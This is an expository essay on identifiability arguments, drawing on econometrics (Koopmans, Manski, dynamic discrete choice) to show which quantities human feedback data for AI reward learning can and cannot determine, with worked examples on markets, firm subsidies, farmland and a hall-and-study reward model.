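# Identifiability arguments as a guide to what alignment data to collect

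## What identifiability means and how the argument works

In statistics and econometrics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine its value. The idea matters for AI because developers train AI systems on human feedback. People show a system how to do a task, choose between its answers, score them or correct them, and a learning algorithm infers what people want from these records. Some of what developers hope to learn cannot be inferred from such records, however many they collect. An identifiability argument can show this before anyone pays for the data.

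### More data and different data

The economist Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps. The first, estimation, goes from a sample to the probability distribution that generated it, and improves as the sample grows. The second goes from that distribution to what the researcher wants to know. To study the second step alone, Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knew the distribution exactly, as if from unlimited observations. Any question the researcher still could not answer is an identification problem. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, credit Koopmans with coining the word "identifiability".

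Koopmans's first example was a market, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Somebody records the price p and the quantity sold q of one good each day. Buyers follow the demand curve q = 10 − p and sellers the supply curve q = 2 + p, and unrecorded influences shift both curves a little each day. Averaging the two curves, with weights of two-thirds on demand and one-third on supply, gives a false demand curve, q = 7⅓ − p/3. Weights of two-fifths and three-fifths give a false supply curve, q = 5.2 + p/5. The false curves slope the right way and fit every day's price and quantity as well as the true curves do, so recording another thousand days would not reveal the error. But they give the wrong answer about a tax of one unit per sale, which would cut the quantity sold by half a unit under the true curves and by an eighth of a unit under the false ones.

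Recording a different variable does help. Suppose the good is a crop and the data also include rainfall, which affects supply but not demand. Any average that includes the supply curve now depends on rainfall, so it can no longer be mistaken for the demand curve. This makes the demand curve identifiable, though not the supply curve. If rain has no effect on the crop, the rainfall data don't help identify the demand curve either. In 1915, as Lewbel recounts in *The Identification Zoo* (2018), Philip Wright pointed out a real case of this confusion, in which an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve.

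Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) formalized this example in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same distribution of data. A feature of the world is identifiable, or point-identified, if it has the same value in every hypothesis that is observationally equivalent to the true one. The most useful property of this definition is that it applies to each feature separately. In another of Koopmans's markets, demand depends on this year's income and last year's. Price and quantity records from that market don't narrow down the effect of price on demand, but they do identify how much last year's income matters relative to this year's.

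For a long time econometricians treated identification as all or nothing. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) set out the alternative, partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if unlimited data narrow it to a set of values, called the identified set, but not to one value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) dates the start of this research programme to 1989.

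The standard example is a survey with missing answers. Suppose a company asks its users whether they approve of an AI assistant. 80% reply, and 70% of those approve, which is 56% of all users. The other 20% might all disapprove or all approve, so the true approval rate lies somewhere between 56% and 76%. With 10,000 users, the sampling error at either end is about half a percentage point. With a million, it is close to zero, but the interval is still 20 points wide.

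Nonresponse on this scale is common. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the main US household survey of employment, whose response rate fell from close to 90% to 67.1% in a decade. They point out that adding respondents at the same response rate does not reduce the problem. Only an assumption or a different type of data can, such as administrative records on the incomes of people who declined to report them. If the company assumes that silent users feel as the others do, the approval rate is exactly 70%, but that precision comes entirely from the assumption. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, says that richer data can ease this dilemma but not remove it.

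### What the feedback is and what it is for

Four kinds of human feedback recur in AI training:

- A demonstration is a record of someone doing the task, as when a driver's phone logs the route to work.
- A comparison is a choice between two options, as when a manager picks the better of two draft emails.
- A rating is a score on a scale, such as four stars out of five for a hotel.
- A correction is a change to something already done or under way, as when a passenger tells the taxi driver to turn left here instead.

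In each case, a feedback channel is the rule that turns the person's values into data. It includes what the person sees and which answers the form allows. For example, the manager given two drafts cannot reply that both are bad.

Researchers usually represent what the person wants as a reward function, a numerical score for each step of behaviour. The steps take place in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. It consists of a set of states (where the car is, how heavy the traffic is), a set of actions (the available turns), the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting distribution over states, the reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The return of a course of behaviour is its discounted sum of rewards:

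G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward of the first step, R₁ of the next, and so on. The discount factor sets how much the future counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its face value, and with γ = 0.99 about 90%. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning in computer science. Economists do much the same under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Estimation is hardly a concern with that much data, but adding more trips doesn't help answer whether trips can reveal the reward at all.

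To work backwards, one needs a choice model, an assumed link from a person's values and beliefs to what the person does or says. The simplest has people always taking the best action. A more forgiving one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice:

P(a in state s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best action. Machine-learning researchers often read the formula as a description of fallible people. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive a formula of the same form by assuming that people make no mistakes but respond to things the observer cannot see.

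Applied to two options A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), softmax choice becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which many systems that learn from comparisons assume:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

With β = 1, an option that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95% of the time. Only the difference in scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats rewards learned from human comparisons as partially identified.

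### Testing a data source against its use

Does that leftover ambiguity do any harm? It depends on what the reward is for, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Treat the data source as a function f, which takes the true reward function and returns everything that unlimited data from that source would show. Treat the intended use as another function g, which takes a reward function and returns the thing the developer needs, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice if

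f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every two reward functions R₁ and R₂. The reasoning is short. A sound learning algorithm ends up with some reward that matches the data, and nothing in the data determines which. If all the matching rewards lead to the same output, it makes no difference which one the algorithm lands on.

In this example, an assistant books transport for a traveller. There are three outcomes (train, plane and coach) and three candidate reward functions. When the train is full, the assistant may also have to choose between the plane and a waiting list that gives an even chance of the train or the coach. The table assumes the traveller wants the highest expected score, and its last column uses the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.

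| | Train | Plane | Coach | Best of the three | Plane or waiting list? | Prefers train to plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 4 | 3 | 0 | Train | Plane (3 against 2) | 73% of the time |
| R₂ | 4 | 1 | 0 | Train | Waiting list (2 against 1) | 95% of the time |
| R₃ | 14 | 13 | 10 | Train | Plane (13 against 12) | 73% of the time |

Suppose first that the data consist of the traveller's ranking, free of error. All three rewards put the train first, the plane second and the coach last, so f is the same for each and the scores are not identifiable. The assistant can still book the best of the three, because every reward that fits the ranking has the train on top.

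R₁ and R₂ fit the ranking equally well but call for opposite decisions about the waiting list, which makes them a witness pair. Asking for the same ranking again, even a thousand times, would not distinguish them, and neither would a better algorithm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about demonstrations, attributing the failure to identify the reward to the model rather than the estimator. Asking one new question, "Would you rather have the plane or the waiting list?", would settle the decision.

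The difference between R₁ and R₃ is harmless. It is ten points for every outcome, so it doesn't affect any choice among these outcomes or among gambles on them.

The same relation puts data sources in order. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, one source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that look alike through the first also look alike through the second. A ranking carries ordinal information, the order of the options and nothing else. Bradley-Terry frequencies carry cardinal information as well, meaning the relative size of the gaps. Anyone who has the frequencies can work out the ranking, and the frequencies separate R₁ from R₂ where the ranking does not, so they are strictly less ambiguous. (That noisy answers should be worth more than perfect ones is odd, and the section on pairwise comparisons returns to it.)

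Anything a developer computes from the ranking, such as a reward model or a policy trained on that model, therefore has the same ambiguity as the ranking.

Sometimes two data sources each contain information that the other lacks. For example, how often people choose the train over the plane fixes the gap between those two options, but not the gap between plane and coach, which requires choice frequencies for that pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. However, they also note that most of the sources they studied appear to have similar kinds of ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same, so combining them may reduce ambiguity less than their variety suggests.

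The unknown in the test doesn't have to be one person's reward. Basse and Bojinov define identifiability over any set of possibilities, using the same two functions, one for what the researcher observes and one for what the researcher wants to know. The unknown can be a whole population, for instance. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that groups whose welfare differs can produce identical comparison data.

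Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because f represents infinite data. If every score in the table is multiplied by ten, the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 still separates R₁ from R₂ in principle, but the traveller would pick the plane over the train about once in 22,000 answers under R₁ and once in ten trillion under R₂. Any sample of practical size would probably show the train chosen every time under both. Skalse and colleagues leave to later work the question of how much a finite data set of each kind reveals.

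### Why the verdict depends on the choice model

The frequencies in the table separated R₁ from R₂ only because we assumed that β is the same for every pair of options. β would vary if the traveller were more careful about some pairs than others. The Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the odds in favour of the first option) equal to β times the gap in scores. Under R₁ with β = 1, the log-odds are 1 for train over plane, 3 for plane over coach and 4 for train over coach. R₂ gives the same log-odds if β is ⅓ for the first pair, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. Without the assumption, then, the two rewards are observationally equivalent again, and the same answers no longer settle the waiting-list decision.

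Data can sometimes refute such an assumption. With a single β the log-odds must add up, as 1 + 3 = 4 does here, so frequencies whose log-odds don't add up would rule out a single β. More generally, Koopmans and Reiersol say that an assumption can be tested when it excludes some distributions of data that the wider model allows. But passing the test does little to show that β is constant, because a varying β can also produce log-odds that add up, as R₂ has just shown. Support for a constant β has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how people answer questions of this kind. Koopmans and Reiersol thought scientific honesty required researchers to choose their assumptions on such grounds and resist choosing them because they make the interesting quantity identifiable.

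Inferring people's reward functions from their behaviour requires a model of how they choose, and no realistic model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. The usual models are far simpler. Most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, although a large body of behavioural research suggests that they do not. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

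A finding that something is identifiable therefore holds only for people who choose roughly as the model assumes. A finding that something is not identifiable extends further. If two rewards match under a strict choice model, they also match under any looser model that includes the strict one as a special case, so assuming less about human behaviour cannot make an inadequate data source adequate. A model that differs from the strict one without including it can still reverse the finding, as the switch from error-free rankings to Bradley-Terry answers did in the traveller example.

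## Stating what the data must settle

The test in the previous section compares a data source with a use, so the first step is to write the use down. It should be as specific as "Choose between the plane and the waiting list when the train is full", because a use like "Learn what users value" is too vague to test.

### From repeated choices to values on reflection

A target is the quantity or decision that a developer wants the data to settle. The table lists seven targets for the same traveller, roughly from least to most demanding.

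| Target | Example | What the data must fix |
|---|---|---|
| The same choices again | What will the traveller book next month, given the same options? | How often each option wins |
| The best policy in the same setting | What should the assistant book? | Which option is best, allowing for uncertain outcomes |
| Behaviour in a changed setting | What would the traveller book if the coach line closed or trains became unreliable? | Whatever part of the reward the change brings into play |
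| Welfare | How much better off would a railcard make the traveller? | The size of the gain |
| The full utility function | How does every possible trip compare with every other? | All the gaps between scores |
| The spread of values across people | How many travellers would lose if the coach line closed? | A distribution of reward functions |
| Values on reflection | What would the traveller want after learning about emissions and thinking it over? | Something the recorded choices may not express |

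The first target passes the test automatically, because the data directly show what the developer needs to know. The developer needs only a good record of how often each option wins, not a reward function.

The second target does need a choice model, because the best booking may differ from the usual one and somebody has to decide which recorded choices were mistakes. Given a correct model, this target is still fairly easy. Skalse and colleagues found that almost every data source they studied narrows down the reward enough to find an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. The main exception was error-free comparisons because, as the waiting list illustrated, an order of outcomes doesn't settle choices between gambles. They also point out that developers often train with algorithms that are not guaranteed to find the best policy. These developers may want a reward that ranks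 all policies correctly, so that the system at least settles on a good one, but that is a harder target.

The order is less strict towards the bottom of the table. The spread of values across people is a different unknown from one person's utility function, and either can be harder to learn. For example, if travellers choose the train over the plane in 60% of pooled answers, each traveller may switch between the two, or some may always choose the train and the rest always the plane. A further problem with values on reflection is that a person may not have settled them yet, which a later section discusses.

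### Identified answers from an unidentified model

Economists have studied the third and fourth targets most closely, because governments want to know what a policy would do before they adopt it. Such a prediction is called a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which counterfactuals are identified when the reward function is not. They define a counterfactual as identified if every reward function that fits the data predicts the same response, which matches the test above.

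Their main argument takes only a few lines. Pick one action, J, as a reference. Write r_a for the list of rewards that action a brings in each state, F_a for the table of probabilities with which a leads from each state to the next, γ for the discount factor and I for the identity matrix. Every reward function that fits the observed choices satisfies

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹

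The data determine A_a and b_a but leave r_J free, because a reward now and a reward later can stand in for each other. Any values for r_J will do, and the formula then supplies rewards for the other actions that reproduce the observed choices exactly. (This assumes that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the unseen influences on choice.)

Now suppose a policy changes the rewards for each action to H_a r_a + g_a, where the matrix H_a rescales or mixes the old rewards and g_a is an amount fixed in advance. It may also change the transition probabilities, which turns A_a into Ã_a. Behaviour after the change satisfies an equation of the same form:

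H_a(A_a r_J + b_a) + g_a = Ã_a(H_J r_J + g_J) + b̃_a

Here b̃_a depends on the new choice probabilities and the new transitions, but not on the rewards. The new behaviour is identified exactly when the unknown r_J drops out, which requires

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J for every action a other than J

Most of the results follow from this condition. If the policy adds a known amount to some rewards, both H matrices are the identity and the transitions stay the same, so the condition holds whatever the amount. It also holds if the policy removes an action, as long as the remaining actions lead where they did before. If the policy changes only the transitions, the condition becomes Ã_a = A_a, which generally fails. The condition also fails if the policy cuts the cost of one action by a percentage and leaves the other actions unchanged.

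Giving one group another group's rewards is unsafe if the swap covers only some of the actions. If it covers all of them, the prediction is identified when both groups face the same transitions. Adding a new action is unsafe unless its reward and consequences are suitable combinations of those of existing actions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that very few linear changes to rewards are safe whatever the transitions are. An analyst can add known amounts, multiply every reward by the same number or shift all of them by the same constant, but must check any other linear change against the transition data.

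Data that identify behaviour may not identify welfare. Suppose that travel came to matter twice as much to the traveller in the earlier example, so that every score doubled. R₁ and R₃, which differ by ten points everywhere, would still predict the same choices, but a traveller who takes the train would gain 4 points under R₁ and 14 under R₃. If the change instead adds a known amount to the scores, Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that its effects on behaviour and welfare are both identified. The absolute level of welfare is harder still to identify. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, note that it remains unidentified even when a firm's payoffs are known except for a constant.

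### A subsidy for firms entering a market

The first application in the 2021 paper is a numerical example with a known true answer. Each period a firm decides whether to be active in a market where demand is high, medium or low. Entering costs 9. An established firm that stays earns a variable profit of 13.5, 6 or about 0.17, depending on demand, and pays a fixed cost of 5.5. If it leaves, it sells its equipment for a scrap value of 10. The discount factor is 0.95. An analyst knows the variable profits and sees how often the firm enters and leaves, but has no data on the entry cost, fixed cost or scrap value.

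The firms' choices are not enough to identify the scrap value, the entry cost and the fixed cost separately. If the scrap value rises by 1, the entry cost rises by 0.95 and the fixed cost falls by 0.05, firms make the same decisions as before. An entrant pays 0.95 more for equipment that will fetch 1 more next period, which is worth 0.95 today. An established firm gains 1 if it leaves, but it also gains 1 if it stays, because its fixed cost is 0.05 lower now and the higher scrap value later is worth 0.95 today.

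Analysts usually avoid this problem by setting the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. The table shows the result for a firm outside the market when demand is low, under two subsidies that are worth the same in reality. One takes 0.9 off the entry cost and the other takes 10% off it.

| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
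| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, 0.9 off | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, 10% off | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value, 0.9 off | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain in the firm's value, 10% off | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

All three columns fit the original data perfectly and correctly predict the effect of the fixed subsidy, but their predictions for the percentage subsidy differ widely. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, meaning the firm is paid to enter, so taking 10% off reduces that payment and the subsidy acts as a tax. With the fixed cost set to zero, 10% off is worth 11.35 instead of 0.9, and the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

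The same example includes a change in transitions whose effect is identified, despite the general rule. If all three levels of demand become equally likely every period, the predicted chance of entry at low demand rises from 73% to 87% in every column. The columns agree because demand affects only the variable profits, which the analyst already knows. The prediction is reliable only if demand has no effect on the three costs, as the example assumes.

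Predictions are less accurate when the cost is borrowed from elsewhere. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues gave the firm the entry cost of a second, more profitable market, the true chance of entry at low demand rose to 91%, while the two shortcuts predicted 82% and 100%.

Whether a shortcut does harm therefore depends on the question. Alegre Canton (2026), in *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models*, starts from the prediction an analyst wants and asks which parameter to fix in order to get it. One example is this same model with a 20% tax on operating profit. Fixing the scrap value at a slightly wrong number hardly affects the prediction, while a similar error in the fixed cost distorts it much more. The figures above suggest why. When demand is high, the true tax bill is 1.6 (20% of 13.5 − 5.5). Setting the scrap value to zero makes it 1.5, and setting the fixed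 cost to zero makes it 2.7. So setting the scrap value to zero has little effect on the tax prediction, even though it reverses the effect of the entry subsidy. Alegre Canton lists ten earlier studies that fixed the scrap value and four that fixed the fixed cost, and observes that researchers often inherit such choices from previous work.

### Land prices as extra data

The second application uses real data on American farmland. The economist Paul Scott had modelled field owners who decide each year whether to plant crops. Their reward depends on the returns to each use of the land and the costs of switching between uses. The effect of returns on choices is identified, but the switching costs are not. To complete the model, Scott assumed that leaving a field out of crops involves no switching cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the model on that assumption, using data on 515 counties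 between 2010 and 2013 and 132 counties from 2008. Then they dropped the assumption and used resale prices of farmland instead.

Resale prices show the field's total value, which choices alone can't reveal because they show only how much better one action is than another. Once the analyst knows the field's value in every state, they can calculate this year's reward by taking the current value and subtracting next year's discounted value and a correction derived from the choice frequencies.

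The researchers used resale prices to reject Scott's assumption. Under that assumption, planting cost an average of $722 an acre on land that had grown crops the year before and $2,584 on land that had rested for a year. It is hard to see why a year's rest would make planting so much more expensive. With resale prices, the averages were $1,229 and $1,119, so planting was slightly cheaper after a year's rest. But the confidence intervals around these averages are wide, and the new estimates also depend on an assumption, that land sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner.

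The researchers then used both versions to make two predictions. One was the long-run elasticity of land use, which measures how strongly the area under crops responds to a lasting rise in crop returns. Both versions gave 0.57, as the theory implies, because a change in crop returns affects only the identified part of the reward. The other was the response to a rise in replanting costs that resembles a fertilizer tax. Rested soil recovers nutrients and needs less fertilizer, so the researchers set the rise at a tenth of the estimated benefit of resting the land. The version with resale prices predicted 16% less cropland. The version with Scott's assumption wrongly predicted 32% more, because its estimate of the benefit of rest was negative, which turned the tax into a subsidy.

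Before buying the land-price data, an analyst could have worked out that it would not change the estimated elasticity but might greatly change the estimated effect of the tax. More years of planting records would have made both estimates of the tax's effect more precise without closing the gap between them.

### Imitating people and acting in new situations

The first target in the table is for a developer who wants a system to do what people do in situations people have already faced. Records of behaviour are the right data for that target, and more of them will help. A system that acts in new situations needs more than these records, and how much more depends on what is new. Taking a tool away from an AI agent resembles removing an action. Giving it a new tool resembles adding one, and old choices determine how the new tool should be used only if it is, in effect, a mixture of the old tools.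 Moving an agent from a simulator to the real world changes the transitions, since the same action may now have different results. Skalse and colleagues prove that data from the first environment can then leave the reward almost unconstrained in the second. The next section explains this theorem.

Economists ask what people would do after a change, while a developer asks what the agent should do for them, but both answers can depend on the part of the reward that the old choices don't determine. Scott at least chose a value for that part openly. A reward-learning algorithm also assigns it a value, so the finished reward function will look complete even though the data didn't determine all of it. Skalse and colleagues note that when the new situations are very different from the old ones, the result depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions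 over others.

Some kinds of feedback are less exposed to this problem. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that static choices, where today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation, need fewer conditions. For these choices, a change in transitions is harmless, although percentage changes and new actions can still cause problems. Comparing two finished translations is a roughly static choice, unlike demonstrating how to run a project for a month, where early actions affect later situations.

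### When nobody knows the use yet

Developers often collect feedback before they know everything they will do with it, and one data set may serve several systems, so it seems unreasonable to ask them to name a target in advance. They could instead aim to learn the full reward function, which would serve every later use.

Econometricians have had a similar ambition. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) describes the attempt to estimate "policy invariant" parameters, which an economist could measure once and then use to predict the effects of many policies. Heckman judged the record of this approach to be mixed at best, because economic data had yielded few stable parameters. His verdict dates from 1999 and concerns economies, but it is a reason for caution about learning a person's reward function once and using it everywhere.

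Recovering the full function also requires much more varied data. Liu and Lin study firms whose profits depend on what a rival does. Even with two states and two actions for each firm, recovering one firm's payoffs up to a constant takes data from at least two sets of transition probabilities and three different patterns of behaviour by the rival. The patterns must also differ enough for the payoffs to be estimated precisely. A rival that enters 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time in three settings technically meets the requirement, but an analyst would need an enormous sample to learn anything from such small differences. In their data on American Airlines and Southwest, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the cases. The best-measured contrast that depended on Southwest's presence had an interval 52.7 units wide, while observed behaviour spanned only 8.9.

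A more practical answer is to name a family of uses. A developer may not know exactly which options a future assistant will offer, but may be fairly sure that they will be some of the options in the choice data, or the same options with known penalties added. Choice data are enough for all such uses if the choice model is right. Another developer may expect an agent to work in places where its actions have unfamiliar consequences. Even without knowing which places, that developer can conclude that records of past choices alone probably won't be enough.

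Partial identification can still bound the answers for uses outside the family. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) find that only a narrow set of counterfactuals is point-identified in models of choice over time, and they derive bounds for quantities such as average welfare. The analyst can add mild assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the bounds. If the bounds are still too wide to support a decision, the new use needs new data.

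## What demonstrations reveal when the person plans well

Even under ideal conditions, demonstrations leave much of a person's reward function undetermined. In the ideal case, the person knows what every action leads to, plans ahead, and makes only the random errors that softmax choice allows. The developer trying to learn the reward function knows the choice model, including β, and has unlimited recordings. The next section deals with real people, who have biases and false beliefs that the developer doesn't know about.

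### Counting rewards and choices

Suppose a person moves between a hall and a study. At each step they either stay where they are or go through the door, which always works. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 in the hall and 1 in the study, and going through the door gives 0 in either direction. The discount factor is 0.9.

Staying in the study forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the hall, going straight to the study is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while waiting one step first is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. Waiting is worth 0.4 less than the best action, so it has what researchers call an advantage of −0.4. Leaving the study is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 10 for staying, so its advantage is −1.9. If the person chooses by softmax with β = 1, they stay in the hall 40% of the time and leave the study 13% of the time.

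Unlimited recordings would reveal those two percentages exactly, but there are four rewards to find. In general, X states with A actions each have AX rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the recordings supply only (A − 1)X independent numbers. That leaves X rewards free, one for each state.

The economist John Rust proved in 1994 that models of this kind are not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what the analyst has to fix before the data determine the rest: the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences on choice, and the present and future rewards of one reference action. Any values the analyst picks for these will fit the data, as the previous section explained for the reference action.

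If people cared only about the present step, their choices would at least identify the difference between the rewards for two actions in the same state. When they also care about the future, different combinations of immediate and later rewards can explain the same choices, as with the firm entering a market. Going to the study is worth 0.4 more in total than waiting, but that could be because the person likes being in the study or because they like walking through the door.

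### Potential shaping and the discount factor

Under the rival reward in the table, the person gets 9 for entering the study, 0 for being there and −10 for leaving.

| | True reward | Rival reward | Short-sighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall: stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Hall: go | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Study: stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Study: leave | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |
| Value of being in the hall | 9 | 9 | 0 |
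| Value of being in the study | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of staying in the hall | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Advantage of leaving the study | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Best action in the hall if the door jams | Stay | Push the door | Push the door |

Under the rival reward, going is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 and waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. In the study, staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. The advantages are the same as under the true reward, and so are the best actions and the softmax percentages, which makes the two reward functions observationally equivalent.

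The rival comes from a general recipe called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The recipe adds a potential at each step and, after discounting, subtracts the same potential at the next. Over a whole course of behaviour, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The person can't change where they started, so these terms don't affect any choice. In the example, the hall has potential 0 and the study has potential 10. The true reward gives 1 for every step in the study, while the rival gives the whole discounted value, 9, at the door. Each state has one potential, which accounts for the X free rewards.

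The short-sighted reward in the table uses each state's true value as its potential, which turns the rewards into advantages. The best available reward is then 0 in both rooms, so the future is always worth 0, and a person with these rewards would behave the same way with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.5 or 0. We therefore cannot tell from the recordings whether the person plans ahead at all. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the general result that every forward-looking model of this kind has a short-sighted equivalent.

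Computer scientists faced the same problem when Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In the simplest case, a reward that is equal everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any error-free behaviour. Ng and Russell addressed this by picking the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust describe the later algorithms as using different principles to pick one reward from those that fit.

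Such a principle is an assumption about the person, even if it looks like a technical detail. Rawat and Rust report, for example, that the widest-margin rule amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. In the door example, that would mean choosing something like the last column of the table.

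Maximum-entropy methods also assume that the person values some randomness for its own sake, whereas economists attribute the occasional waits in the hall to unseen influences. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so demonstrations cannot show which is correct. The difference could matter for an assistant that always sends the person to the study, because on the economists' account it would sometimes override a good reason for waiting.

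### What optimal and softmax behaviour determine

So far each reward has depended only on the state and the action. It could also depend on what happens next, which matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the door sticks one time in ten, leaving the person in the hall, and the true reward for trying it is 0 either way. Another reward function could give −1 when the door opens and 9 when it sticks. Its average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as the true reward. The person must decide before knowing whether the door will stick, so only the average affects the decision.

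Redistribution over successor states is any change to the rewards that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. This includes any change to the reward for a transition that never happens, because that transition contributes nothing to the expected reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function fits a person's softmax behaviour exactly when it differs from the true one only by potential shaping, redistribution over successor states, or both. The result holds whether the person plans as if they will act perfectly from the next step on or allows for their own future randomness.

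When rewards depend only on state and action, redistribution disappears and only shaping is left. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) state the result in this form in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They add that observing behaviour doesn't distinguish the scale of the rewards from the randomness of the choices. Someone with half the rewards and twice the β would act identically.

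Error-free behaviour reveals less. Suppose the recordings show every optimal action in every state, including ties. Skalse and colleagues prove that another reward function R₂ fits these recordings exactly when some function Ψ assigns each state a number such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality when a is optimal under the true reward and strict inequality otherwise. The expectation is over the next state s′, and Ψ(s) is the value of state s under R₂. To build a rival, then, choose any value for each room, give the best action exactly the reward that produces it, and give the other action any reward that falls short. All four rewards in the door example can vary, and the recordings supply only two inequalities.

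Suppose a new armchair would add 0.5 to the reward for each step spent in the hall. With softmax recordings and a known β, the developer can work out that staying in the hall would become the best action, because 0.5 is more than the shortfall of 0.4. Error-free recordings show that there is a shortfall but not how large it is, so the developer can't tell from them whether the armchair would make staying the best action.

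Good planners also avoid some states. A person who starts in the study and never errs will never enter the hall, so the recordings will contain nothing about what they would do there. Skalse and colleagues show that the demonstrations leave the rewards in such unvisited states almost unconstrained. The main restriction is that these rewards cannot make it attractive to leave the path the person took. A softmax chooser eventually tries every action, so only unreachable states are missing from the recordings.

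None of this is a problem for a developer who, like those in the previous section, only wants the best policy for the setting the data came from. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, for softmax behaviour, the data also identify how much better one policy is than another in that setting.

### When the door jams

Suppose the door jams, so that "go" leaves the person pushing against it in the hall. Under the true reward, staying earns 0.5 a step, for a total of 5, and pushing earns nothing. Under the rival reward, pushing earns 9 a step, for a total of 90. An assistant that had learned the rival reward from perfect data would push the door forever.

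This failure depends on tying rewards to the state and action, so that "go" earns 9 whether or not the door opens. The shaping formula gives the 9 only for reaching the study if it uses the state that actually comes next. A person who pushes and stays in the hall then gains no potential, so pushing earns 0, as it does under the true reward. Shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

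But once rewards can depend on the next state, redistribution becomes possible. Recordings of a door that always opens contain no example of someone pushing it and staying in the hall, so a reward function that assigns 9 to that outcome fits them perfectly. So however the developer writes the rewards, some other reward function fits all the data but is wrong about the jammed door.

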